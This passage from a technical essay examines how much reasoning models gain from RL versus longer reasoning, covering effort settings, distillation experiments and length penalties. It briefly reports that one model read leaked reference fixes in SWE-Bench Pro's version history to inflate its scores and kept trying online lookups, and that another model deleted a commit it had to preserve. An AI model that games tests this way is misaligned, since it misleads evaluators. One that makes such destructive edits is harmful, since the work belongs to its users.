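Here *C* is the computation spent on RL, *R* is the accuracy at the start, *A* is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, *M* is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The longer limit raised the ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, each with an error margin of about 2 points. It also moved the halfway point from 2,542 GPU hours to 11,272. At 11,272 GPU hours, the fitted curve for the shorter limit has already made about 95% of its gain. A researcher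 who stopped both runs early would conclude that longer answers made RL worse.

Khatri and colleagues also found that training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off at the token limit. In their main recipe, the software interrupts the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and tells it to answer. For most of the run, fewer than 5% of answers were cut off. The model made large gains with forced answers in this recipe, whereas Qwen gained nothing from them at 8,000 tokens. One likely reason is that most of Qwen's answers were too long for its limit when training began.

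The 3.5-point difference between the two ceilings probably combines two effects, since the model trained with the longer limit could presumably write longer answers in testing too. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training limit from that of the test limit. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the roots of polynomials, with limits from 128 to 4,096 tokens, then tested every version with a limit of 4,096. Accuracy on new polynomial problems peaked with a training limit of 256 tokens and fell slightly at higher limits. Accuracy on a different kind of problem, arithmetic expressions with mixed operations, rose steadily as the training limit increased to 4,096.

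The models trained with very short limits learned a different method. Early in training they earned almost no reward. Then their answers suddenly became much shorter and the reward began to climb, until they were giving answers with hardly any working. This worked well enough for polynomials but transferred poorly to arithmetic. A training limit can therefore affect accuracy even when every model has the same budget in testing. Comparing models at a fixed budget controls for length only in testing, so part of the gain attributed to RL may depend on how long the model could reason during training.

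## Effort settings within one model

Many current reasoning models have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that controls how much the model reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adjustable thinking budget was an early, similar control. The setting looks like a natural experiment because the model has the same weights (its learned parameters) at every level. A change in pretraining data might explain part of the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but it can't explain why one model scores higher at high effort than at low. The two scores also fill the trained model's row of the four-cell table, so subtracting the low-effort score from the high-effort score gives the model's lengthening gain.

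Comparing effort settings isolates the effect of reasoning length only if the setting affects accuracy solely through the amount of reasoning, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. Whether it holds depends on how developers build the settings and on what else the model does differently at each one.

### How developers build the levels

OpenAI trained its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b to reason at a level set by a keyword in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives "Reasoning: low" as an example and reports that higher levels make the average chain of thought longer. *K2-V2* (2025) added three similar levels to another open model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Its developers used gpt-oss-120b to help produce the examples,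 so an effort setting can pass from one model to another by imitation.

DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models for its three modes (no thinking, high and max), with a different length penalty and context window for each (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It then trained a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the single model had written itself. Max mode also adds an instruction to the system prompt to be very thorough and to write out every rejected hypothesis. In DeepSeek's tests of reasoning and knowledge, the three modes had context windows of about 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens. On mathematics, DeepSeek gave the larger model a different prompt in max mode that asked for a rigorous proof. The published scores therefore compare modes that differ in training, instructions and context window, as well as in the length of their reasoning.

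Other developers penalize token use during RL. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling this way, with a per-token penalty and an effort value that can vary continuously. To see how a penalty can produce different effort levels, suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with 1,000 tokens, 80% with 4,000 and 90% with 16,000, and a correct answer earns 100 points. With a penalty of 10 points per 1,000 tokens, the short answer has the highest average score (50 points, compared with 40 for the middle one and −70 for the long one). At 1 point per 1,000, the middle answer scores highest (76, compared with 59 and 74), and at half a point, the long one does (82, compared with 59.5 and 78). If the model is given the penalty in advance, RL can teach it a different way of working for each.

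Low effort in such a model therefore differs from high effort stopped early, and the difference greatly affects the measured gain from length. On AIME, Zavidnyi and colleagues' starting model scored 78.3% with 64,000 tokens but only 9.4% when forced to answer at about 4,000. The version trained under that shorter limit scored 35.9%. If a developer built one model that gave the trained version's short answers at low effort and the starting model's long answers at high effort, moving from low to high would add about 42 points. Comparing high effort interrupted at 4,000 tokens with high effort at full length would instead show a gain of about 69 points. Training the low setting better makes the gain from length appear smaller.

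Anthropic is less specific about its methods. Its guide for software developers, *Effort*, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and does not explain how the company trained it. The setting affects everything the model writes, including the commands it sends to other software. At low effort, Claude tends to send fewer of these commands and to act without first explaining a plan. An Anthropic tutorial adds that lowering the effort cuts time spent planning, exploring options and checking work. By Anthropic's account, then, the setting changes what the model does as well as how long it takes.

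### What one model did with more effort

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks, keeping the tasks, prompts and surrounding software the same for each model while changing the effort level. Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, need a single written answer. The others test agents, which act in many steps. In Terminal-Bench, a model completes 89 tasks by typing commands into a computer, and in SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes problems in real software projects. For SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers used a sample of 44 tasks. These are the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026:

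| | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

The last two rows differ because the original SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's version history, which can contain the fix that the project's programmers eventually wrote. Sol read this reference fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. It scored 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most network access, it scored 59.1% at both settings.

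With only 44 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true gain on the corrected version could be well above or below zero. The corrected version may also understate what extra effort can do, because Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of the tasks at extra-high, compared with 9.1% at low, and those attempts did not help. Some other models did gain on the corrected version. Kimi K3 rose from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at its maximum, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 54.5% to 72.7%. But Claude Sonnet 5, which gained 25 points from low to extra-high on the original version, lost 7 on the corrected one.

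Sol's runs grew longer because the model was doing a different kind of work, so the effort setting fails the exclusion restriction. One could still defend the original 16 points as a gain from length, since a longer run gives the model more time to look through old versions of the code, but the gain depended on there being something to find in them.

More effort also led to more checking. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. Between Sonnet 5's lowest and highest reasoning levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The extra checks did not change the result in either group. Sometimes a more careful run does harm. GLM-5.2 passed a task about cleaning up a code repository at lower effort, but at maximum effort it checked more and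 also rewrote the project's history, deleting a commit that it had to preserve.

For an agent, "length" includes the number of steps it takes as well as its chain of thought. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, the average number of model calls per task rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Almost half of the cost increase came from rereading the growing record of earlier steps. Each extra step can also give the agent new information, such as the output of a test, that it couldn't get by reasoning alone, so part of an agent's gain from higher effort comes from that information.

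### Lost tasks and chance

When Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but lost eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models lost some tasks between their lowest and highest effort levels. Such losses can occur even when the total rises. From low to medium effort on GPQA, Inkling gained 16 questions overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

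This is weak evidence that higher effort caused the losses, because each Terminal-Bench task was run only once at each level. Suppose Sol has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level. It will then solve the task at high and fail it at extra-high 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and do the reverse equally often. Forty such tasks would produce about six losses and six gains even though the levels perform equally well. If 13 tasks change and each is equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five happens more than half the time.

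Sun and colleagues likewise describe the losses as observed reversals, not as proof that higher effort lowers the chance of success. They also examined DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, with four runs per task at each effort level. When Claude Sonnet 5 went from high to extra-high effort, it gained seven tasks and lost twelve, even though a task counted as lost only if all four runs failed. But across the models, they found such reversals about as often as would be expected by chance.

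They advise starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds that the answer is wrong. Compared with always using extra-high, this raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Much of the extra success probably comes from having a second attempt, rather than from low effort solving tasks that high effort can't. On DeepSWE, two attempts at extra-high solved 79.9% of the tasks, while one at low followed by one at extra-high solved 76.8% and cost about 37% less. The same order held for all five models tested.

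### How much the top levels add

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks. Their measure of efficiency divides the gain in percentage points by the factor by which the number of tokens grows, so their figures also imply how many more tokens each step took:

| | Step | Tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | Medium to extra-high | ×2.3 | +2.3 |
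| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra-high | ×3.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra-high | ×5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | High to extra-high | ×1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | High to extra-high | ×1.7 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to max | ×2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | High to max | ×1.6 | +2.4 |

Wani and colleagues suggest that the two declines come from overthinking, in which a model reasons its way from a good answer to a worse one. They may be right, but 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, is only three or four questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with a smaller increase in tokens, so the gains from longer reasoning depend as much on the test as on the effort level.

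Part of the pattern also comes from measuring gains in percentage points near the top of a scale. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, scored 75.7%, 85.3%, 94.7% and 96.7% on AIME 2026 at its four effort levels. The last step adds only 2 points, compared with 9.4 for the step before, but it removes more than a third of the remaining errors, cutting the error rate from 5.3% to 3.3%.

Sometimes the test itself limits the gain from higher effort. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the dictionary sense of 4,861 words in context. Going from low to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6% and roughly doubled the cost. Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost a fraction of a point, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% at low to 84.3% at high. The experts who reviewed the hardest items often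 disagreed about the right sense, so a model near 95% may have few real errors left for more reasoning to fix.

A null result can also mean that the setting hardly changed the amount of reasoning. In *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), agents sort scattered records into folders. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra from medium to high effort changed its average score by −1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7. The average scores of three identical runs at medium effort were within 0.4 points of each other, though scores on individual tasks differed by a mean of 5.9 points between two of those runs. High effort used only 12% more tokens than medium, so this result gives little evidence about the effect of doubling the tokens.

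More effort can still raise scores substantially for the best models on hard tasks, although it has stopped helping on many older benchmarks, where those models have little left to gain. On the 210 data-analysis tasks of *Argo-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3, 45.1, 47.6 and 51.8 as effort rose from low to extra-high, and the last step added more than the one before it. GPT-6.1 Sol doubled its score, from 24.6 to 49.5, but two other companies' models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, scored highest at medium effort.

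### A ceiling or a multiplier

Studies also disagree about how the setting affects reasoning on easy problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave the two gpt-oss models six kinds of reasoning task, including simple arithmetic. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low. On longer tasks, the setting changed the number of tokens more, but much less than the kind of task did. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training determines how the model divides its tokens among problems.

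Sun and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier. On tasks that a model solved at every level, where extra reasoning wasn't needed, they found that the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The two studies used different models, and a problem that is easy for GPT-5.6 can still take many steps, unlike a two-digit sum. Hu and Wang would also have seen the same results if their models had learned to do little work on sums at any level. Since a word in the prompt sets gpt-oss's level, any ceiling in it is presumably a learned behavior.

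Even in gpt-oss, higher effort improves accuracy on harder questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems, sorted by how hard people found them. On the hardest third, the model scored 69.2% at high effort and 53.8% at low effort, but high effort had no significant advantage on the easiest third. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, both gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium. The average gain from longer reasoning therefore depends on the share of hard problems in the test, even for one model with one setting.

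### Comparing models at different levels

A leaderboard that gives each model its best score often compares one model at extra-high effort with another at high, which Philippov and colleagues warn against. In their data, GPT-5 Mini leads GPT-5 Nano by 12.9 points when both run at low effort and by 6.4 when both run at high. The lead is 13.7 points with Mini at high and Nano at low, and 5.6 with Mini at low and Nano at high. The problem is smaller at the top of their table, where GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 keep the same order at high effort, the highest level that all three offer.

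However, two models set to the same effort level don't necessarily do the same amount of reasoning. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5, and advises users to test the levels again when they switch. In *Argo-Bench*, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash run at high effort when medium is requested, since they have no separate medium level. Comparing two models at high effort can therefore be as uneven as comparing one at high with another at medium, so measuring the gain at a fixed budget still requires counting tokens.

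### The missing starting model

Luna's AIME score rises from 75.7% to 96.7% across the effort levels that OpenAI trained, so longer reasoning adds 21 percentage points for the finished model. Customers need this information to choose a level, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on RL. The starting model's scores are missing, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with long reasoning was.

Some models have an effort level called "none", which turns the reasoning off. A score at this level is not a reliable stand-in for the score of the model before RL, because the model at none has had the same RL as at every other level. On AIME, GPT-5.6 Terra scores 7.3% at none and 89.7% at low. If its RL mostly rewarded answers that followed long reasoning, the training gave it little practice at answering without reasoning, and the 7.3% could be lower than the starting model's score.

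Turning reasoning off doesn't always mean less work. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME with reasoning set to none and 72.3% at low, presumably because, like 3.7 Sonnet, it worked through the problems in its visible answers. On agent tasks that Luna solved at every level, it needed 21.5 calls per task at none and 5.4 at low, and cost more than four times as much at none. Filling the starting model's row would require running the pre-RL version of the model at both lengths, which only OpenAI can do for the GPT-5.6 models.

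## Long reasoning learned by imitation

A model can learn to reason at length without RL by imitating written examples. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes out its reasoning on many problems. Researchers then train another model (the student) to predict each piece of written reasoning, called a trace, token by token, as in pretraining. No program scores the student's own answers.

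Distillation can be used to test whether the gains are separable without access to a company's unreleased models. If a student model that has never had RL imitates long reasoning traces and gains as much as it would have from RL, then RL on the student isn't necessary for that gain. Several experiments show that a student can do without RL. It is harder to show that the length of the reasoning is responsible, because a teacher's traces differ from the student's own text in much more than length.

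### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built the finished R1 by alternating RL with training on examples. It then used R1's reasoning to train smaller models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training set had about 800,000 examples. A version of R1 that had been through one stage of RL wrote about 600,000 of them, which were solutions to reasoning problems. The researchers sampled several solutions per problem and kept only correct, readable ones. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the programming examples about 7,400. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing and translation.

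DeepSeek trained six open Qwen and Llama models on this set, with no RL. On AIME 2024, the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model, scored 16.0% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score to 26.7%, still slightly below what the smallest student scored with one long answer per problem.

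DeepSeek also ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained model it had used to make the 32-billion-parameter distilled student. The model wrote over five million answers of up to 32,768 tokens each during more than 10,000 training steps. The RL-trained model then scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 72.6% and 57.2% for the student.

So this student didn't need RL of its own. It gained more from imitation than from RL, which suggests that imitation doesn't just teach the long reasoning that RL would have taught. The traces must have contained something that the smaller model's own RL run didn't find. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the student, and a large model may discover methods that a smaller one can follow but would rarely find itself. The comparison also doesn't control for answer length, so the student may have done better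 after imitation because it wrote more, wrote better, or both.

Longer answers aren't enough by themselves to raise scores. In early experiments, DeepSeek ran RL on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores hardly improved. RL worked better on Qwen2-Math-7B, which scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Still, the 7-billion-parameter student that imitated R1 scored 55.5%.

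### A thousand traces

Muennighoff and colleagues built s1-32B to find out how little imitation is enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solve each one. They then removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, and picked 1,000 of the rest from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

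The table compares s1-32B with DeepSeek's two models and two other distilled models that Muennighoff and colleagues list, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B. All five have 32 billion parameters.

| | Training examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
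| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's student | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| RL directly on Qwen2.5-32B | none | none | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

After training on a thousand traces, s1-32B matched DeepSeek's RL run on all three tests. The comparison isn't exact, because s1-32B started from a model that had already had instruction tuning, which often includes some RL. The choice of teacher also seems to matter. Bespoke-32B, which imitated R1, scored 20 points higher on AIME than Sky-T1, which imitated QwQ on the same number of examples. Every student in the table scored below its teacher on AIME, where Gemini scored 60.0%, QwQ 50.0% and R1 79.8%.

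Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model already has the ability to reason after pretraining and that the fine-tuning only activates it. A model does seem unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 1,000 examples. Training on all 59,000 traces instead raised the AIME score only to 53.3%, which is one more problem out of 30.

However, the choice of the thousand traces mattered. Training on a random thousand gave 36.7%. Training on a thousand spread evenly over subjects, without regard to difficulty, gave 26.7%, the same score as before training. The thousand longest traces did well on GPQA but worse than the chosen set overall, which suggests that length alone did not determine how good the traces were as training data.

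A student can gain a good deal from traces even when many of their answers are wrong. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

### Short and long answers from one teacher

A student model that imitates R1 learns from a teacher that is better at mathematics and also writes longer answers. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using one teacher for both long and short answers. The teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, can reason or not at the flip of a setting, and it answered the same questions both ways. In one pair of answers, it counted the integer solutions of *xyz* = 2003. Both answers reach 12, one in 2,806 characters and the other in 26,747.

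They made 1.6 million such pairs and trained five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on either the short answers or the long ones. None of these student models received RL in this experiment. On mathematics and on general tasks with open-ended answers, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on long answers matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter student trained on short ones. On general multiple-choice questions, the benefit of long answers was small and inconsistent, and the smallest model did best when trained only on short answers.

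The long answers increased the computation needed to run a student about 7-fold on open-ended tasks and 10- to 15-fold on general multiple choice. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 4.7 times as much as a 3-billion-parameter one. On open-ended tasks, the small student with long answers therefore uses about one and a half times as much computation as the large student with short answers, for similar accuracy. *Scale or Reason?*, a revised version of the study with 18 benchmarks, concludes that at equal computation, short answers from a larger model are usually as good as any alternative. Long reasoning becomes competitive only on open-ended tasks and in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

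This is better evidence for the value of long reasoning than the DeepSeek comparison, since the teacher and the questions are the same. But the students still differ in both the text they imitated and how much they write. In the study, imposing a token limit on the long-answer students lowered their accuracy substantially, but a student that reached the limit gave no answer.

Boizard and colleagues also trained students on mixes of long and short examples. When 25 to 50% of the examples were long, the students did significantly better at mathematics than students trained only on short answers, and still answered concisely. They switched abruptly to long answers only when more than half of the examples were long. So some of the benefit of imitating long traces appears even without much longer answers. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because results varied a lot from one proportion to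 the next.

### Imitating text from before and after RL

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, ran the nearest thing to a comparison between a teacher with RL and one without. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a version of it that had been through RL on the MATH training problems. They collected up to eight correct answers per training problem from each, then trained the original model on one set or the other. These are the scores on MATH-500:

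| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.6% |
| Original model, after imitating its own correct answers | 63.4% |
| Original model, after imitating the RL-trained version's correct answers | 74.2% |
| RL-trained version | 74.8% |

Training the original model to imitate the RL-trained version's answers gained it 11.6 of the 12.2 points that RL had added. Training it on its own correct answers gained it 0.8. Both sets of answers had passed the same check, so RL must have changed the correct answers themselves, not just how often the model produced them. The small gain from the model's own answers also makes it unlikely that RL had mostly taught it the right format, since those answers would have taught that too.

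The RL-trained version's answers were no longer than the original model's, and they contained fewer words like "wait". In this model, then, the student gains from better text of ordinary length, without needing RL or long reasoning. The test at the start of this section doesn't account for that possibility, because it rests on the assumption that whatever isn't due to the RL procedure must be due to length. The result comes from small models on a benchmark with fairly short solutions, and may not extend to problems that need 20,000 tokens.

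Kim and colleagues also distinguish accuracy, the chance of a right answer on one attempt, from capability, which they measure by pass@256. RL raised accuracy in their models but not capability, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student improved on both. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, against 56.7% for the model it started from, and doubling the starting model's attempts to 512 didn't help.

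To find out why, they trained a student of their own on traces from QwQ-32B, using only problems that the starting model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that such traces could teach it a style of reasoning but no new knowledge. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the starting model disappeared as the number of attempts increased. Of 18 hard problems that the starting model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, this student never solved seven, and DeepSeek's student never solved two.

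Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge. That may be right, but the two students differed in more than knowledge. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples, while Kim and colleagues' trained on at most 30,000, from a different teacher and on easier problems. Removing every problem the student can't solve also removes the problems that most need long reasoning, along with any unfamiliar mathematics. The difference on AIME 2025 is also only four problems out of 30. Their more general point still holds. RL works with what the model already has, while a teacher adds something from outside, so comparing the two isn't a fair way to measure the value of the RL procedure.

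### RL after imitation

If imitation transferred everything RL provides, adding RL afterwards would not improve a model. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BudgetThinker* while teaching models to keep to a stated token budget. Their software inserts a marker into the chain of thought after each eighth of the budget to show the model how much is left. They first trained the models to imitate 41,000 solutions containing these markers, then ran GRPO on 14,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and, to a lesser extent, answers whose length came close to the budget.

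On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with imitation and then RL did better than the same model trained with imitation alone at every budget tested. The software made both versions answer when the budget ran out, so adding RL to imitation improved performance at a fixed budget. More imitation might have produced the same gain, because the RL stage also gave the model new problems and more practice at working within a budget.

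On harder problems, the two training stages helped little. With 10,000 tokens on AIME 2024, the fully trained model scored 28.90%, and the model before either stage scored 28.88%. With 2,000 tokens, the scores were 16.25% and 14.80%. The starting model was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, so it had already learned from R1's traces.

### RL further upstream

In nearly all these experiments, the traces come from a teacher trained with RL. R1 certainly was, and Kim and colleagues count s1 among the many projects that distil RL-trained models. The 26 minutes it took to train s1-32B therefore show how quickly a model can learn long reasoning from existing traces, but not how much compute it takes to produce such reasoning in the first place, or whether RL is the only way to do it.

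The choice of examples can also bring RL into imitation. DeepSeek sampled several solutions per problem from R1 and kept the correct ones. Tsilivis and colleagues analysed a simplified form of RL in which a model imitates its own correct answers, whereas here the student imitates another model's. Correctness checks therefore shaped R1's traces twice, first during R1's training and again when DeepSeek selected the examples. The traces used to train s1-32B didn't go through the second check, so s1-32B is better evidence that a student can learn long reasoning without it.

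Two other methods make imitation harder to distinguish from RL. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that models that could already reason became much worse at programming after extensive training on a teacher's text. It attributes this to the mismatch between the teacher's style and the student's, and its method has the two take turns writing each trace. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4, goes further by having the student write the whole answer and learn to match the teacher's token probabilities.

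In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own answers, as in RL, but the teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for the whole answer. The student writes the long text itself, so it is not merely copying it. RL still contributes indirectly, at least in DeepSeek's case, because the specialist teachers were trained with it.

A clean test would need long traces with no RL behind them. The experiments so far fill three of the four combinations:

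| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher without RL | Kim and colleagues: almost no gain from the model's own answers | Missing |
| Teacher with RL | Kim and colleagues: nearly the whole gain from RL | DeepSeek, s1-32B, and Boizard and colleagues: large gains on mathematics |

The comparisons above again lack a case of long reasoning without RL. People could write the traces, and Kim and colleagues mention projects in which annotators wrote answers with the detours and corrections typical of reasoning models, but none of the comparisons uses such answers on their own. DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some traces in a more conversational style, but R1-Zero had produced the originals. DeepSeek also reports that models trained on a strong teacher's outputs consistently do better than models trained on human-written data. This is weak evidence against human traces, because most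 human-written solutions leave out the dead ends and so usually differ from the teacher's outputs in length as well as authorship.

A pretrained model could also be the teacher. Yue and colleagues found long, self-correcting solutions among 2,048 samples from a model without RL, so a researcher could collect enough of these and train the same model on them. The researcher would have to select them for length and checking, regardless of whether the answers were right, because selecting for correctness would bring back a simple form of RL. This might work, as the training of s1-32B suggests, since half of its traces were wrong. The test would also need a control model trained on short answers from the same pretrained model to the same problems, and the pretrained model must not have already seen text from reasoning models on the web.

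## Reinforcement learning that shortens the reasoning

In some RL runs, accuracy rises or holds steady while the answers get shorter. When accuracy rises, longer reasoning can't have caused the gain, so these runs look like the clearest evidence that training helps on its own. But many of them only keep accuracy about level with shorter answers, and most start from models that had already learned to reason at length.

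### A penalty on long correct answers

R1-Zero's reward gave a right answer a score of 1 at any length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, subtract something for length. A wrong answer still scores 0, and a right one scores

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation describe the lengths of the right answers to the same question. σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answers to a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.4. A right answer of 3,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.89, while one of 5,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.71, so training favours the shorter one. Since α is below 1, even a very long right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

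Arora and Zanette trained two of the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using 3,200 problems and only 100 RL steps. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.0% (1,547) | 93.2% (4,086) | 56.3% (12,837) |
| RL, no penalty | 92.6% (1,271) | 92.7% (3,416) | 54.1% (11,800) |
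| RL, α = 0.1 | 90.3% (528) | 91.0% (2,568) | 53.0% (10,802) |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 83.6% (133) | 84.4% (1,678) | 49.9% (8,798) |

With a penalty, answers were shorter but accuracy fell on all three tests. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to shortening its answers without losing accuracy. With α at 0.05, its average answer length on MATH-500 fell from 5,278 tokens to 2,606, while accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.5%.

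We can test whether the training achieved more than a simple cut-off would by comparing the trained model with the starting model under a token limit. On MATH-500, the larger starting model scored 88.9% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, using 3,316 on average. The model trained with the mild penalty (α = 0.1) scored higher with fewer tokens. On AIME, the hardest test, that penalty achieved nothing that a cut-off wouldn't have. The starting model scored 54.3% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, using 10,467, while the trained model scored 53.0% using 10,802.

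The penalty also causes a problem in GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If all the answers to a question are right, their scores differ only because of the penalty. Arora and Zanette show that if those scores are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the best one gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α, so a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one. In their experiments, the division made answers shorten very fast, and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out.

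Other designs have failed too. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes RL in which a second model judged the answers by ranking them without seeing the reasoning. Rewarding the shortest reasoning drove its length to zero. A two-sided rule, which pulled the length towards a target, cut reasoning by 60% but lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that rewards for short answers can make answers longer, while rewards for long answers can make the model repeat itself.

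### Training to a stated length

A penalty of this kind shortens answers by an amount that the user can't choose. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the length in the prompt instead ("Think for 1,000 tokens") and trained a model to follow it. The reward for their first version, L1-Exact, is

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |target − length|

With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly that length scores 1 and a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.4. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0. The second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. A correct answer starts at 0.5 and gains in proportion to the unused tokens or loses in proportion to the overrun, but the total must stay between 0 and 1. With the same rate of 0.0003 and a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.8 and one of 3,000 scores 0.2.

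Aggarwal and Welleck then compared L1, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with models that don't reason at length. They chose L1's targets so that both sides wrote about the same amount. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, again with tokens in brackets:

| Compared with | That model | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
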